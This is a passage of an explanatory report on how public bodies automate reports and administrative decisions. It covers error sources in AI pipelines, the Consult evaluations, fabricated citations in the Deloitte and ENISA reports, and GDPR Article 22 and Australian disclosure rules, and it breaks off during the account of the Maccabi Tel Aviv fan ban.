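# Automating reports and administrative decisions with AI in public bodies

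## Reports, decisions and the public bodies that automate them

Automated decision-making in government is the use of a computer system to take an official decision, or a step that largely settles it, with little or no human judgement in the individual case. Examples include a program that calculates and pays a pension, and one that scores grant applications and drops the lowest fifth before anyone reads them. An automated report is a document or dashboard for which software has collected, analysed or written up the data, whether or not a person edits the result. The two subjects are related because officials in large organisations seldom meet the people or visit the places they decide about. They work from reports, so whoever prepares a report has some influence on the decision.

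Public service bodies provide or regulate a public service. They include government departments, councils, hospitals, schools, police forces and agencies that give grants. Most have long used computers. Australian benefit offices digitised early, and according to the chapter on welfare in Bednarz and Zalnieriute's *Automated States* (2023), software protected them against the worst errors while they were losing experienced staff. Newer software can read and write ordinary prose, so public bodies can now automate the paperwork around a decision as well as the calculations.

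How much a machine can take over depends partly on discretion, the freedom the law leaves an official to choose between outcomes after weighing the circumstances of a case. If a regulation opens a programme to everyone aged 18 or over, the official has no discretion once they know an applicant's date of birth. A council has a good deal of discretion when deciding whether to keep supporting a half-empty care home if the next one is an hour's drive away.

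### From record to action

Suppose a council in England pays for places in local care homes. Its staff produce a monthly report on care services, and one month the report leads the council to move money away from one home. The example is invented, but the data behind it exist. Getting from the records to the change in funding involves seven kinds of work: collecting, collating, analysing, reporting, recommending, deciding and acting.

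Care providers submit figures about their services through Capacity Tracker, an online system. Under the government guidance *Adult social care provider information provisions*, they must update it every month within a seven-day window that opens on the 8th, and ministers can fine private providers that ignore a request or file false information without a reasonable excuse. Care homes have had to report their total beds and occupancy since 31 July 2022, according to the background notes to *Adult social care provider statistics, England*. A manager can type in these figures, or the home's booking software could supply them.

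Collating means putting those returns beside the council's other records, which cover different people. The December 2025 update of *Adult social care provider statistics, England* explains that Capacity Tracker covers every provider registered with the Care Quality Commission, the English care regulator, and everyone in their care, with one return per provider. Councils' records on individuals cover only people who receive long-term support through the council or are being assessed by it. A home might therefore report 40 residents while the council's files show 22 people living there. Both figures could be right, because the other 18 may pay for their own care. Software can match the two sets of records, but someone has to specify beforehand which differences matter.

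The analysis then turns the figures into occupancy rates and trends, although some homes will not have replied. The May 2026 update of *Adult social care provider statistics, England* (2026) counted 359,215 care home residents in the 93.0% of providers that responded, so a national total needs an assumption about the rest. The invented council faces the same problem on a smaller scale, and a spreadsheet or forecasting program will handle it however its designer chose. Staffordshire County Council says on its page for care providers, *Capacity Tracker*, that the returns help it learn about the state of the local workforce and local capacity, among other things. On its own page about the system, also called *Capacity Tracker*, the provider association Care England lists efficient commissioning, the planning and buying of care, as one purpose of timely data.

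After that, most of the work is done in words. A person or a program writes a two-page report saying that occupancy at a home in the north of the county has fallen for four months. A recommendation follows that the council book fewer beds there in advance. A manager with the authority to do so makes the decision by accepting the recommendation. The council then acts on it by sending the home a letter, amending the contract and paying less.

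A council can automate any of these links and leave the others to people. One council might use software for everything up to the draft report, then have its managers discuss the recommendation for a week. Another might compile every figure by hand but have its payment system reduce the booking whenever occupancy stays below 80% for three months. Only the second council has automated its decision, even though it uses far less software.

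### Four kinds of tool

The software itself comes in four main kinds, which go wrong in different ways. The OECD's *Trends and early lessons from the use of AI* draws on 200 examples from 11 functions of government. (The OECD, or Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, is a club of 38 mostly rich democracies.)

A rule-based system applies conditions that people wrote in advance. A simple administrative example is an age check, in which the program compares a date of birth with the limit in the regulation and accepts or refuses. The same facts always give the same answer, and an auditor can read the rule. But if the rule is wrong or omits an unforeseen circumstance, the system repeats the mistake in every case the rule applies to. Australia's Robodebt scheme sent out 470,000 incorrect debt notices in this way.

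A predictive model gives a case a score or class based on past cases. Sweden's public employment service uses one called BÄR to estimate a jobseeker's chances of finding work, and the estimate guides the training and support on offer. The errors of such models are statistical, so a model can do much better than chance across thousands of people and still put a particular person in the wrong class, even if its code has no bugs. Errors can also be more common for some groups than for others. Bednarz and Zalnieriute describe a Flemish tool that wrongly placed jobseekers born abroad in the group at high risk of long-term unemployment 2.6 times as often as others.

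A language model is an AI system, trained on text, that reads and writes documents in response to instructions. French officials use one called Albert to search regulations, summarise information and draft replies to the public, and a human agent checks the final wording. The characteristic error of language models is fabrication, commonly called hallucination, in which the model produces a false statement, figure or reference as if it were real. A fabricated occupancy rate, for example, can be harder to notice than a broken spreadsheet formula, because it appears in a fluent sentence among true ones, while a broken formula often produces an obviously odd result.

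An AI agent is a language model that carries out a chain of steps with software tools, such as searching a database and then sending a letter. The OECD's *Digital governments at a turning point* (2026) gives the example of Estonia's Bürokratt, a network of government AI services still at an early stage. It is meant to let a person request a new passport in one place, with an agent dealing with the responsible authority and the person confirming the important steps. The United Arab Emirates also has a plan for AI agents in government. An agent can make all the errors of a language model, and a mistake early in the chain affects the steps that follow. The agent may also have changed a record or sent a letter before anyone notices the mistake.

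Systems in use often combine the four. In the council's case, fixed rules could match the records, a predictive model could forecast next winter's occupancy, a language model could write the two pages and an agent could notify the home. An error in the final letter might then have come from any of them.

### Decisions about people, about organisations and about the body itself

Canada has one of the more careful official definitions of a decision. Its federal Directive on Automated Decision-Making binds about 97 institutions. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* defines a decision as administrative if it could affect the legal rights, privileges or interests of a person or business. The directive covers more than what is ordinarily called automated decision-making, since it also applies when software only gives an officer a score or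 a summary and the officer decides.

A decision about a person may concern a benefit, a permit or admission to the country. A decision about an organisation applies to a company, a charity or another public body. Examples include grants, contracts and, in Canada, permission to sell a new medicine. Internal management decisions concern the body's own money, staff and equipment. In Belgium, for instance, software forecasts slippery roads so that the authorities can place de-icing crews in advance.

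The council's monthly report could be used for all of these. Booking fewer beds is a decision about an organisation, moving a resident to another home is a decision about a person, and giving the council's contract managers a different set of homes to watch is internal management. But these categories overlap. A home that loses its bookings may close, and its residents will then have to leave without any official having considered their individual cases. A finance director may see a staffing cut as internal management, but for whoever loses the job it is a decision about a person. Canada's directive covers federal employees as well as the public.

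### How far governments had gone by 2026

The broadest international figures come from the OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government*, a chapter of its Digital Government Outlook 2026. Of the 36 member countries that took part in the survey, all except Israel used AI in at least one area of central government. Use was strongest, and had grown most, in public bodies' internal processes and in public services.

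| Area of government | Countries using AI, 2023 survey | Countries using AI, 2025 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Internal processes | 23 of 33 (70%) | 31 of 36 (86%) |
| Public services | 22 of 33 (67%) | 27 of 36 (75%) |
| Policymaking | 11 of 33 (33%) | 13 of 36 (36%) |
| Oversight and accountability | No data | 12 of 36 (33%) |

The OECD attributes the gap to the nature of the work. Sorting documents and routing cases are structured tasks, whereas policymaking and oversight involve higher stakes, more contestable judgements and data from more places. Of the 36 countries, 15 already used generative AI, which includes language models, to produce automated reports or summaries that inform decisions, and 20 used it to help staff with tasks such as drafting and searching.

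In these figures, a country counts as a user in an area if it has at least one application there. The OECD collected the answers in the first half of 2025 and asked about 2023 and 2024, so figures published in 2026 describe the position at the end of 2024. Germany and the United States did not take part. Governments reported their own use, and although the OECD checked the answers in several rounds, some are puzzling. Sweden reported AI in public services in the 2023 survey and none in the 2025 one, yet its employment service uses BÄR. The survey probably underestimates use today, and it does not measure how much of the work the software does.

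Much of the AI used in government was of older kinds. The OECD found that tax and procurement offices relied heavily on rule-based systems. In a European Commission database, only 61 of the 1,343 uses of AI (4.5%) involved generative AI.

The OECD names a shortage of skills as the most common obstacle. Others include old computer systems and data that is of poor quality or hard for agencies to share. Only half of the 36 countries had a data governance framework to support AI. Buying the software is difficult too. Twenty-one countries gave their agencies central help with AI procurement, and agencies without it risk depending on one supplier and signing contracts that leave responsibility unclear. Controls had not kept pace either. Fourteen countries required a risk assessment before a system went into use, and 11 audited systems afterwards.

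Evidence is the weakest point. Only 10 of the 36 countries had studied the actual or likely results of any government use of AI, while half said they based adoption on evidence of possible efficiency gains or savings. At least eight governments were therefore citing such evidence without a study of their own.

### Why bodies automate

The pressure to automate usually starts with caseload. Courts in many countries face more cases each year with tight budgets and too few staff. The OECD suggests this may explain why justice has so many AI projects even though it is a high-risk field. Brazil's tax courts use AI to group similar appeals and send them to the same officers.

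The most striking claims for automation are about time. The public prosecution service in Buenos Aires has tested a language model that cuts the time needed to draft a ruling from an hour to ten minutes. The OECD reports that Alice, a Brazilian system that screens public purchases for fraud and error, allowed audit processing time to fall from 400 days to 8. Neither figure shows whether the work remained as good.

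Lower cost is the argument for automation that finance ministries find easiest to follow. The OECD's *Governing with Artificial Intelligence* cites an estimate by the Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, that AI could automate 84% of repetitive public service transactions in the United Kingdom and save the equivalent of 1,200 person-years of work a year. This is a projection, and any financial saving would depend on how departments used the time.

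One argument for automating decisions is consistency, because two officials may treat the same facts differently. In 2021 the agency behind Australia's National Disability Insurance Scheme proposed to replace caseworkers' evaluations with scores from standard tests, and to use the scores to select one of 400 template budgets. According to Bednarz and Zalnieriute, the stated aims were to make access fairer between disability groups, and between applicants with and without a good file of recent medical reports, as well as to lower staffing costs and speed up processing. Critics called the plan "robo-planning" and expected smaller and less suitable packages of support. They objected that applicants with the same scores would have started from the same budget, though they can need quite different things. The agency shelved the plan, at least in that form, in July 2021.

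## How AI tools turn records into reports, and where errors enter

Software would produce the invented council's two-page report on care homes in seven steps. It would extract figures from returns and invoices, join them to the council's own files, retrieve the relevant guidance, query the combined data, sort comments from residents' families, draft the text and attach the references. Suppose each step gets 98% of its material right and errors at different steps are independent. A finding that depends on all seven steps then has about an 87% chance of being free of errors (0.98 to the seventh power). Errors are easiest to catch at the step where they arise.

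### Collecting the material

To extract data from a scanned invoice, software first uses character recognition to turn the image into text. A model then assigns each piece of text to a database field, such as the resident's name or the weekly fee. The software may misread a digit, put the right number in the wrong field or record a blank as zero. A tool that the US Department of Veterans Affairs used to review its contracts got their values wrong during extraction. Reconciling totals can catch some of these errors. For example, an invoice might list three residents at £900, £950 and £1,050 a week, with a total of £2,900. If the software reads £950 as £350, the fees add up to £2,300, which doesn't match the stated total. But if it swaps two residents' fees, the total is still £2,900, so someone also has to compare a sample of the extracted rows with the invoices.

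Joining the returns to the council's files is simple if both use the same identification number for each home. Without one, the software has to compare names and addresses, and it may merge Oak House with Oak Lodge or fail to match a home that has changed its name. A join can also count people twice. If a home with 40 residents has two contracts with the council, a careless join gives it two rows and adds 80 residents to the county total instead of 40. To catch double counting, staff can compare the number of rows and the total number of residents before and after the join. They can also read through the list of unmatched records.

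An archive of guidance and old reports is usually too big to give a language model whole. Retrieval software cuts it into passages and converts each into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. It converts the question in the same way and fetches the passages whose numbers are closest. But the closest passage can still be the wrong one. A search for a council's policy on paying for empty beds might return the 2022 version, which is worded almost like the current one, or a rule without the exception two paragraphs below it. The model then writes a fluent answer from outdated or incomplete material. Testers can check for this by asking questions they know the answers to and seeing whether the software fetches the right passage. For a particular report, the author needs the title and date of the document each passage came from, and should search by hand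 for exceptions.

A manager may next ask, in plain English, how many homes lost residents last quarter. A language model translates this into a database query, the short piece of code that fetches the answer. Badly formed code fails visibly, so the more dangerous error is a query that runs but answers a different question. For example, a home that took in ten people and lost six would be counted if the query looks for any departures, but not if it looks for a net fall. A query may also treat a missing return as zero residents. At the national non-response rate of about 7%, this could make seven homes in a county of 100 appear to have emptied. Someone who knows the data should read the code and test it on a dozen records for which they have worked out the answer by hand. They should also be able to click on the figure and see which homes it counts.

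### Sorting what people have written

Complaints, inspection notes and replies to public consultations arrive as free text. Software usually sorts them by first proposing a list of themes from the responses, then assigning each response one or more of those themes. If the list omits a theme, no response can be assigned to it. Two different complaints may share a label, as when "cost" covers both what families pay and what the council spends. The software may also assign a response to the wrong theme. The standard check is double-coding, in which two people label the same sample without seeing each other's labels or the software's, then compare all three sets of labels.

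An average error rate is a poor guide to whether a finding is right. Suppose a council asks the public whether to close a day centre and receives 12,000 responses, 6,100 against closure and 5,900 for it. The software puts 3% of them, or 360, on the wrong side. If more than 230 of those 360 are objections counted as support, the report will wrongly show a majority for closure.

| | Against closure | For closure | Majority |
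|---|---|---|---|
| True count | 6,100 | 5,900 | 200 against |
| 360 errors, spread evenly | 6,094 | 5,906 | 188 against |
| 360 errors, all among opponents | 5,740 | 6,260 | 520 for |

The effect of the software's 360 errors depends on which responses it misfiles, although it is 97% accurate either way. If the errors are spread evenly, it misfiles 183 opponents and 177 supporters of closure, and the two nearly cancel. The majority shrinks by 6%, twice the error rate, but still opposes closure. Chance would typically move the majority by another 37 or so responses, so a reversal is almost impossible. If all 360 errors fall on opponents, the report wrongly shows that the public wants the centre closed. Each misfiled response takes one from one side and adds one to the other, so the errors move the gap by 720, enough to overturn any lead smaller than 53% to 47%.

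One-sided errors are quite likely with software, because it tends to repeat the same mistake wherever the same words appear. A program might count "I fully support keeping the centre open" as a vote for closure because it contains the word "support". If 360 people send a campaign letter containing that sentence, a program that misreads one copy will probably misread them all. Small groups are even more exposed, because the software could misfile all 300 responses from wheelchair users about transport and still have an error rate of only 2.5% across 12,000 responses.

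Double-coding shows the direction of errors as well as their number. A random sample of 500 responses should contain about 15 mistakes. If each mistake were equally likely to favour either side, all 15 would favour the same side in only about one in 16,000 samples. If the council found that pattern, it would have good reason to recount before publishing anything.

### What the tests of Consult measured

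The UK government has tested Consult, a tool that does this sorting, on real consultations. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), in its record *Consult*, describes software that finds topics in the responses and turns them into dashboards for policymakers. Officials can add, edit or remove themes before the tool applies them. DSIT has promised that they will always review both the themes and the sorting.

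Consult's first live test was a Scottish Government consultation on regulating non-surgical cosmetic procedures, which drew about 2,000 responses. The tool scored 0.76 on F1, a measure that runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision (P) and recall (R). Precision is the share of the tool's labels that reviewers agreed with, and recall is the share of the reviewers' labels that the tool found. The formula is F1 = 2PR/(P + R). For example, a tool would score 0.76 if reviewers accepted 76 of the 100 labels it attached and added 24 that it had missed.

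Reviewers left Consult's themes unchanged for 60% of responses, according to the government case study *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking*. They changed something in the other 40% or so, compared with 3% in the day centre example, but their corrections made almost no difference to the ranking of themes from most to least common. This was worth testing because errors strongly skewed towards certain themes could have changed the order. The stable ranking is less reassuring about rare themes, which can lose most of their responses and still stay at the bottom.

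A later evaluation covered a much larger exercise, the Independent Water Commission's call for views. The government press release *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers' money and delivers greater government efficiency* reports that Consult scored 0.79 and 0.82, while human reviewers compared with one another scored 0.74. The human score is a useful comparison because theme labels have no single correct answer. Two careful people will often disagree about whether a complaint about waiting times is also about staffing, so a tool can't be expected to agree perfectly with either.

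The scores may still overstate the software's accuracy. In the Scottish test, reviewers corrected labels that Consult had already attached, and the median review took 23 seconds, according to the summary in Digital Government Hub's *Consult Evaluation*. People tend to accept a plausible answer they are shown, so some of the agreement could come from reviewers seeing Consult's labels first. A sample that reviewers labelled from scratch would show how much. The team that built Consult also ran the evaluation, which is common with new software but is a reason to want an outside evaluation.

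The case study reports that initial testing suggested the tool would be 400 times cheaper than existing methods. The government runs about 500 consultations a year at an estimated total of £20 million, or £40,000 each on average. The saving seems likely to be smaller once the time officials spend checking the output is included. At a median of 23 seconds per response, one person would need about 77 hours to check 12,000 responses, and probably more, because slow cases can pull the average above the median. That is about two weeks of work, which is still quick for a consultation of that size. The Department for Transport, which holds around 55 consultations a year, found manual analysis expensive enough to develop its own tool with the Alan Turing Institute.

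### Drafting, and the time it saves

At the drafting step, a language model turns the tables and passages into sentences. It may change a figure, drop a qualifier such as "may", or add a cause that the data doesn't establish. If occupancy at the northern home fell for four months after a poor inspection, the draft is liable to attribute the fall to the inspection. Sometimes the model invents an event, such as the football match that appeared in an English police report on Maccabi Tel Aviv fans but never took place.

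A reviewer can check the draft by tracing every figure and claim back to a record. This is much faster if the software stores the source query or passage beside each sentence. Tracing can't reveal omissions, so the reviewer also needs a list of what the report should cover, drawn up before reading the draft.

Governments have mostly measured the benefit of drafting tools by asking staff how much time they save. In the last three months of 2024, the UK's Government Digital Service gave 20,000 civil servants Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into programs such as Word and Excel. They reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day, or nearly 6% of a seven-and-a-half-hour working day. This figure is based on the users' own estimates. It excludes any time colleagues spent correcting the results, and does not show whether the departments produced more or better work.

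The Department for Business and Trade tried the same product in the same months, with 1,000 licences. It asked users to keep diaries and also observed people doing set tasks with and without Copilot. Copilot users summarised reports faster and better than the others. They made slides about seven minutes faster, but the slides were worse. They analysed data in Excel more slowly and less accurately, although users had reported in their diaries that they saved time on data analysis. The department's evaluators found no robust evidence that the time saved had raised productivity.

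Both trials used software from late 2024, and models have improved much since, so the spreadsheet result may well be out of date. The mismatch between diaries and observation is more likely to last, because it concerns how well people judge their own speed. A body that wants to know whether an assistant is worth its cost would learn more by counting finished reports, corrections and complaints than by sending out another questionnaire.

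### Fabricated references in official documents

The last step is to attach sources. A language model can generate a reference the same way it generates other text, by predicting likely words from the context. In a report on welfare law, it can name a scholar in that field, a suitable journal and a page range, whether or not the article exists. Software that cites only documents it has retrieved is less likely to invent references, but it can still cite a real document for a claim the document does not support. Both errors can be found by opening each reference and looking for the passage that supports the claim. An automatic link checker detects only dead links.

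Australia has the best-documented failure of this kind. In December 2024 its employment department hired the consultancy Deloitte, for about A$440,000, to review the Targeted Compliance Framework, the computer system that automates penalties for jobseekers. On 1 July 2025, three days before the date on the final report, an official sent Deloitte a list of what she called formatting issues, according to emails released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025). The links in 11 footnotes did not work. Most had a stray space in the address, but three led to a "page not found" error. These links may have had innocent causes, as broken links often do, but trying to find a handful of the cited books would have uncovered a much worse problem.

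The academic Christopher Rudge identified the errors in the Deloitte report as hallucinations, according to Storyboard18's *Deloitte to repay Australian govt over flawed $440,000 report aided by AI* (2025). A journalist from the *Australian Financial Review* raised the errors with the department on 22 August. The report had cited one book attributed to the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford six times and another once, but she confirmed that neither existed. An article attributed to Carolyn Adams also appeared not to exist. Days later, the journalist raised a more serious problem with a quotation attributed to a judge in the Amato case, a challenge to the Robodebt scheme, about who must prove that a debt is owed. The quotation was not in the court's orders, which did not contain the cited paragraphs, 25 and 26. The report had also misspelt the judge's name and given the case number of an unrelated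 migration dispute.

Deloitte explained the cause of the errors in a letter that the Department of Finance (2025) later released. Before issuing the report, its staff had used AI to shorten a summary of the Amato case and to complete and format citations. They gave the software a list of sources and the draft citations, and told it to complete them according to a style guide. The instruction to complete the citations probably caused the errors, because a model given a citation with no title will tend to supply one. Staff reviewed the output and corrected some errors but missed others. The employment department had agreed to a different use of AI, analysing computer code.

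Accounts of the refund vary, partly because the value of the whole contract, about US$290,000, is also reported. The official figure is A$97,587.11, about 22% of the contract. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) asked Deloitte to repay this amount, the final instalment, in a letter of 8 September. A month later, finance officials told a Senate hearing that Deloitte had refunded A$97,587, according to the Australian Greens' *Greens slam Deloitte's unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025).

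In the same letter, the department complained that Deloitte had never told it AI was the cause, although Deloitte had told the finance department that it had done so. A corrected report went online on 3 October, and the news site Region counted more than a dozen errors that had been removed. On 14 October, Deloitte (2025) apologised and accepted that its staff had not followed "appropriate review and oversight processes". The department posted a further corrected version on 3 February 2026, according to its page for the *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025).

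ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, had similar trouble with two reports from October and November 2025. Researchers at the Westfälische Hochschule, a German university of applied sciences, found many passages inconclusive and then discovered that source links did not work. In one report, 26 of the 492 footnotes (about 5%) were wrong, according to *Der Spiegel* figures cited in heise online's *EU cyber agency secretly uses AI for reports*. The researchers saw strong signs that AI had invented the false sources. The October report was probably the agency's annual survey of threats, which ENISA (2025) reissued as version 1.2 in January 2026.

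South Africa's government withdrew its draft national AI policy in April 2026 after at least 6 of its 67 sources turned out to be fictitious. *Fake citations, nonexistent studies* (Bhattacharya, 2026) covers this case and four similar ones involving governments.

Education Scotland, the national agency for school improvement, published a series of papers as evidence for a new curriculum. Brodie Runciman, who trains teachers at the University of Edinburgh, found about 20 references in them to works that did not seem to exist, including *Drama for Change*, credited to an author named Francis. He reported them in April 2026. A paper also stated that more than 200,000 pupils had studied Higher physical education, one subject at one level, when fewer than 150,000 pupils in total had sat the main school qualifications that summer. These details come from *Education Scotland AI Fabricated Sources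 Curriculum Error*, published by Head Topics. Head Topics is a weak source, and its 2026 article wrongly describes a publication date of 2025 as impossible.

Education Scotland corrected the papers and added a note that AI had helped to edit them. It denied that AI had caused the errors, according to Head Topics' *Education Scotland AI Errors Spark Curriculum Reform Crisis*. Runciman doubts this, because the invented works formed part of the core evidence, where an editor would have had no reason to add anything. But Deloitte's experience with its citations suggests that a tool told only to tidy up text can still invent sources, so AI could have caused the errors even if the agency used it only for editing. Head Topics reported that by the end of November the teaching union NASUWT wanted ministers to delay the reform and investigate.

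### Whether the findings survive

Deloitte maintained throughout that the errors did not affect its findings or recommendations, and the department agreed. This defence has some merit, because a false reference to a book on the rule of law doesn't change what a computer system's code does. The reviewers' main job was to compare that code with the law and official policy, and for that they used the code, internal documents and interviews.

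Many of the faults were also trivial. When the department's staff checked each reference, they found a wrong year, a report numbered 3 instead of 2, and two accounting scholars whose first names had been swapped. They accepted one reference because the document was real, although its web address ended in a repeated "dewr.gov.au+2", which looks like text left over from a chatbot's answer. The number of bad footnotes is therefore a poor measure of how reliable a report's conclusions are, at Deloitte or at ENISA.

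On 22 August, Deloitte first assured the department that the errors were confined to the footnotes and reference list. By 26 September, it had to admit that the summary of the Amato case, in the body of the report, also contained errors. The report reviewed a system that can stop people's benefits, and the summary included an invented quotation stating a principle about evidence and debt. A reader who relied on the quotation would have been misinformed about the law.

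The replacement citations raise further doubt about the report's claims. Deloitte had cited six page ranges of a book that Crawford never wrote, and it replaced all six with a single real chapter that she co-wrote. It replaced the missing Adams article on social security with one she had written about the structure of the information commissioner's office, plus a second work by other people. Those sources may be good, but Deloitte chose them after writing the sentences they were supposed to support. A critic quoted in Graphic Online's *Deloitte to pay money back after using AI to write $440,000 report* concluded that the original claims had not rested on any particular source.

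Confirming that a cited source exists does not show whether it supports the claim. Deloitte cited a real article by Terry Carney, under a false title, to support building the system from separate modules. The journalist objected that Carney argues against overly restrictive conditions on benefits. Deloitte called the conflict "largely academic" and replied that a modular system would leave more room for human assessment of complex cases.

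So reviewers need to test the defence claim by claim. They can remove each false source, check whether anything else supports the sentence, and then ask whether a recommendation depends on it. Deloitte's findings about the code would probably pass this test, but its account of the Amato case failed. Education Scotland's papers are in a weaker position because their purpose was to set out the evidence for the new curriculum. If a paper recommends more drama in schools based on a study that nobody carried out, correcting the footnote leaves the recommendation without that support, and the agency has to find real evidence or drop the recommendation.

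## When a report becomes a decision, and who has made it

When the invented council's manager accepts a recommendation to book fewer beds, she makes the decision and the software only advises her, as long as she might have refused. If she accepts every recommendation within a minute of receiving it, the software in effect makes the decision. The law has to distinguish between these situations because people can usually demand reasons for a decision or appeal against it, but can seldom do either with a report. The law also has to establish who made the decision, since a court can't order a program to reconsider it.

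### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

The best-known rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. A benefits office will normally need a law that authorises the decision, and that law must contain safeguards, including at least the right to have a person intervene, to give one's own side and to challenge the result. These decisions may use sensitive data, such as health records, only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest. The United Kingdom inherited Article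 22 and has since replaced it with its own Articles 22A to 22D.

The word "solely" seems to leave a loophole, since an organisation could ask an employee to approve whatever the computer proposed. The main ruling on this point is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), from the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU). Lawyers call it SCHUFA, after the German credit agency involved.

The credit agency SCHUFA gives lenders scores that estimate how likely a person is to repay. A lender turned down a woman identified only as OQ after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and asked it to erase some that she said was incorrect. The agency told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that only the lenders made decisions.

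The court disagreed. Article 22 applies to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects. The regulation doesn't define "decision", and the judges read the word broadly enough to include the calculation of a score. Nobody disputed that software produced the score. As for its effects, the German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. The CJEU concluded that calculating the score was itself a decision if the lender drew strongly on it.

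Part of the reasoning was practical. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain how it had calculated the score. The lender might have to, but it generally doesn't know how the score works, so the applicant would be unable to get the explanation she was entitled to.

A commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023) noted that the judges relied on the German court's description of how lenders behaved. The judges set no percentage above which reliance counts as strong, and the overall rate of agreement with the software would be a poor measure of it. Suppose a program recommends paying 950 claims out of 1,000 and refusing 50. Officials pay all 950 but overturn 20 of the refusals. They have followed the software in 98% of all cases but only 60% of its proposed refusals, so they are clearly using some judgement where claimants have most to lose.

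According to *CJEU delivers important decision on automated decision making under the GDPR*, a note by the Irish law firm Matheson, the ruling could also apply to companies that supply automated assessments for recruitment, healthcare or insurance. Its implications for a council that runs its own scoring software are less clear. The judges were worried about arrangements with three parties, and a council that both calculates a score and acts on it can't send the applicant elsewhere for an explanation. But Article 22 could still apply to the council's final decision if the official who approves it adds no judgement of their own.

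The European Commission has proposed changing Article 22 so that it is no longer a prohibition with limited exceptions, according to EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups. The proposal is part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* later reported that the change was no longer in a draft of the member states' first compromise text. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, but the European Parliament had yet to adopt its own, according to The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* (2026). Article 22 therefore still applies in its original form.

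### Australia's rule on programs that help to decide

Australia uses a wider definition with milder consequences. From 10 December 2026, Australian Privacy Principles 1.7 to 1.9 require federal agencies and many private organisations to disclose certain uses of computer programs in their privacy policies. Parliament added these principles to the Privacy Act in 2024, and Corrs' *Automated decision making preparing for the new transparency obligation* sets out the three conditions that trigger them. The organisation must have arranged for a program to make a decision, or to do something "substantially and directly related" to making one. It must be reasonable to expect the decision to affect a person's rights or interests significantly. The program must also use personal information about that person.

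In *Chapter 1 APP 1 open and transparent management of personal information*, Australia's privacy regulator, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), says a program's contribution is substantial if it is a key factor in helping a person decide, and direct if it is directly connected with the decision. The regulator suggests looking at how heavily staff rely on the output, how likely they are to override it, whether they can see how the program reached it, and how deeply the software is built into their work. The program's output can count whether it is advice or a final answer. A decision in favour of the person affected can also count, as can a failure to decide.

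An organisation covered by the rule must list the kinds of personal information its programs use, the kinds of decisions they make alone and the kinds they contribute to. According to Legal 500's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM)* (2026), even a spreadsheet with formulas may be covered, and failure to comply can lead to civil penalties. But once an agency has published the required details, these principles don't stop it from automating the decision. In the EU, by contrast, an agency may not take a solely automated decision unless it can rely on a contract, a law or consent.

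### A summary, a ranking and a draft letter

Three invented cases show where the two rules differ. In the first, a benefits officer has a 40-page file on a claimant who missed two appointments. A language model summarizes the file in one page and leaves out a letter showing that she was in hospital on both days. The officer reads the page and stops her payments.

The claimant would probably struggle to show that the summary was itself a decision under Article 22. A court can ask how often lenders refuse people with low credit scores, but a summary doesn't point to an outcome in the same way, and two officers could read it and decide differently. Yet the omission may well have determined the outcome of her case. She would have a better argument if she could show that officers never open the files, because everything they knew about a claimant would then come from the program.

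The Australian rule fits this case more easily. A summary that replaces the file is very likely to be a key factor in the officer's decision, so the agency would have to mention such summaries in its privacy policy. This would be of limited help to the claimant, because the policy describes only kinds of decisions, and she could read all of it and not learn that her hospital letter had gone missing.

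In the second case, a housing agency has 300 applications for 20 places. A model ranks them, and staff read the top 60 and choose from those. Nobody reads the other 240, so their ranking always leads to refusal, an even closer link than the one between SCHUFA's scores and the banks' refusals. Article 22 probably applies to these 240 applicants because the ranking is in effect the decision about them, and the agency would then need a law that authorises the procedure. The article probably doesn't apply to the top 60, for whom the ranking is only advice, as long as staff really do weigh their applications.

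Australia's regulator, the OAIC, gives a similar example: software ranks scholarship applications and a panel makes the final choice. The OAIC considers the ranking covered even though the panel can ignore it. The housing agency also couldn't avoid the rule by arguing that it had never decided anything about the 240, because the rule treats failing to make a decision as making one.

The third case is a draft letter that an official always signs. The signing rate alone is weak evidence of who made the decision, because an official who reads each application, chooses the outcome and then asks a language model to write the letter will also sign nearly every draft. The Australian rule excludes software, such as a word processor, that a person uses only to record a decision already made. But an official who receives a draft refusal before deciding is responding to a recommendation. The regulator's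 examples include an AI chat tool that staff use to draft the performance assessments on which promotions depend.

Under Article 22, the signature would count in the agency's favour only if the official had given the application some thought before signing. If officials sent out refusals without reading them, a court that followed SCHUFA could well treat the draft as the decision. The agency's records could help to settle whether the official considered the application. They might show that the official opened it at 10.05 and requested a refusal letter at 10.20, or that the draft was waiting at 9.00 and the official signed it without opening the application.

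### The ban on Maccabi Tel Aviv fans

West Midlands Police produced the report with the invented football match, and the case shows how hard it can be to trace a decision back to a machine. Aston Villa, a Birmingham club, were due to play Maccabi Tel Aviv on 6 November 2025, and the visiting fans were not allowed to attend. Two inquiries have reconstructed how this happened. *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026) gives the preliminary findings of the police inspectorate, which Cooke then headed. *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (Home Affairs Committee, 2026) gives the conclusions of a cross-party committee of MPs.

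The police had good reason to expect trouble. In early September they received intelligence that tension was high and that some local people were calling on others to arm themselves. They still planned at first for the visiting fans to attend, but changed their minds after looking into Maccabi's November 2024 match against Ajax in Amsterdam, where the visit led to serious disorder. On 1 October 2025 they held a video meeting with Dutch commanders. Nobody recorded it, and the British officer who took notes threw them away after turning them into an email. The two sides have since disagreed about what the Dutch said.

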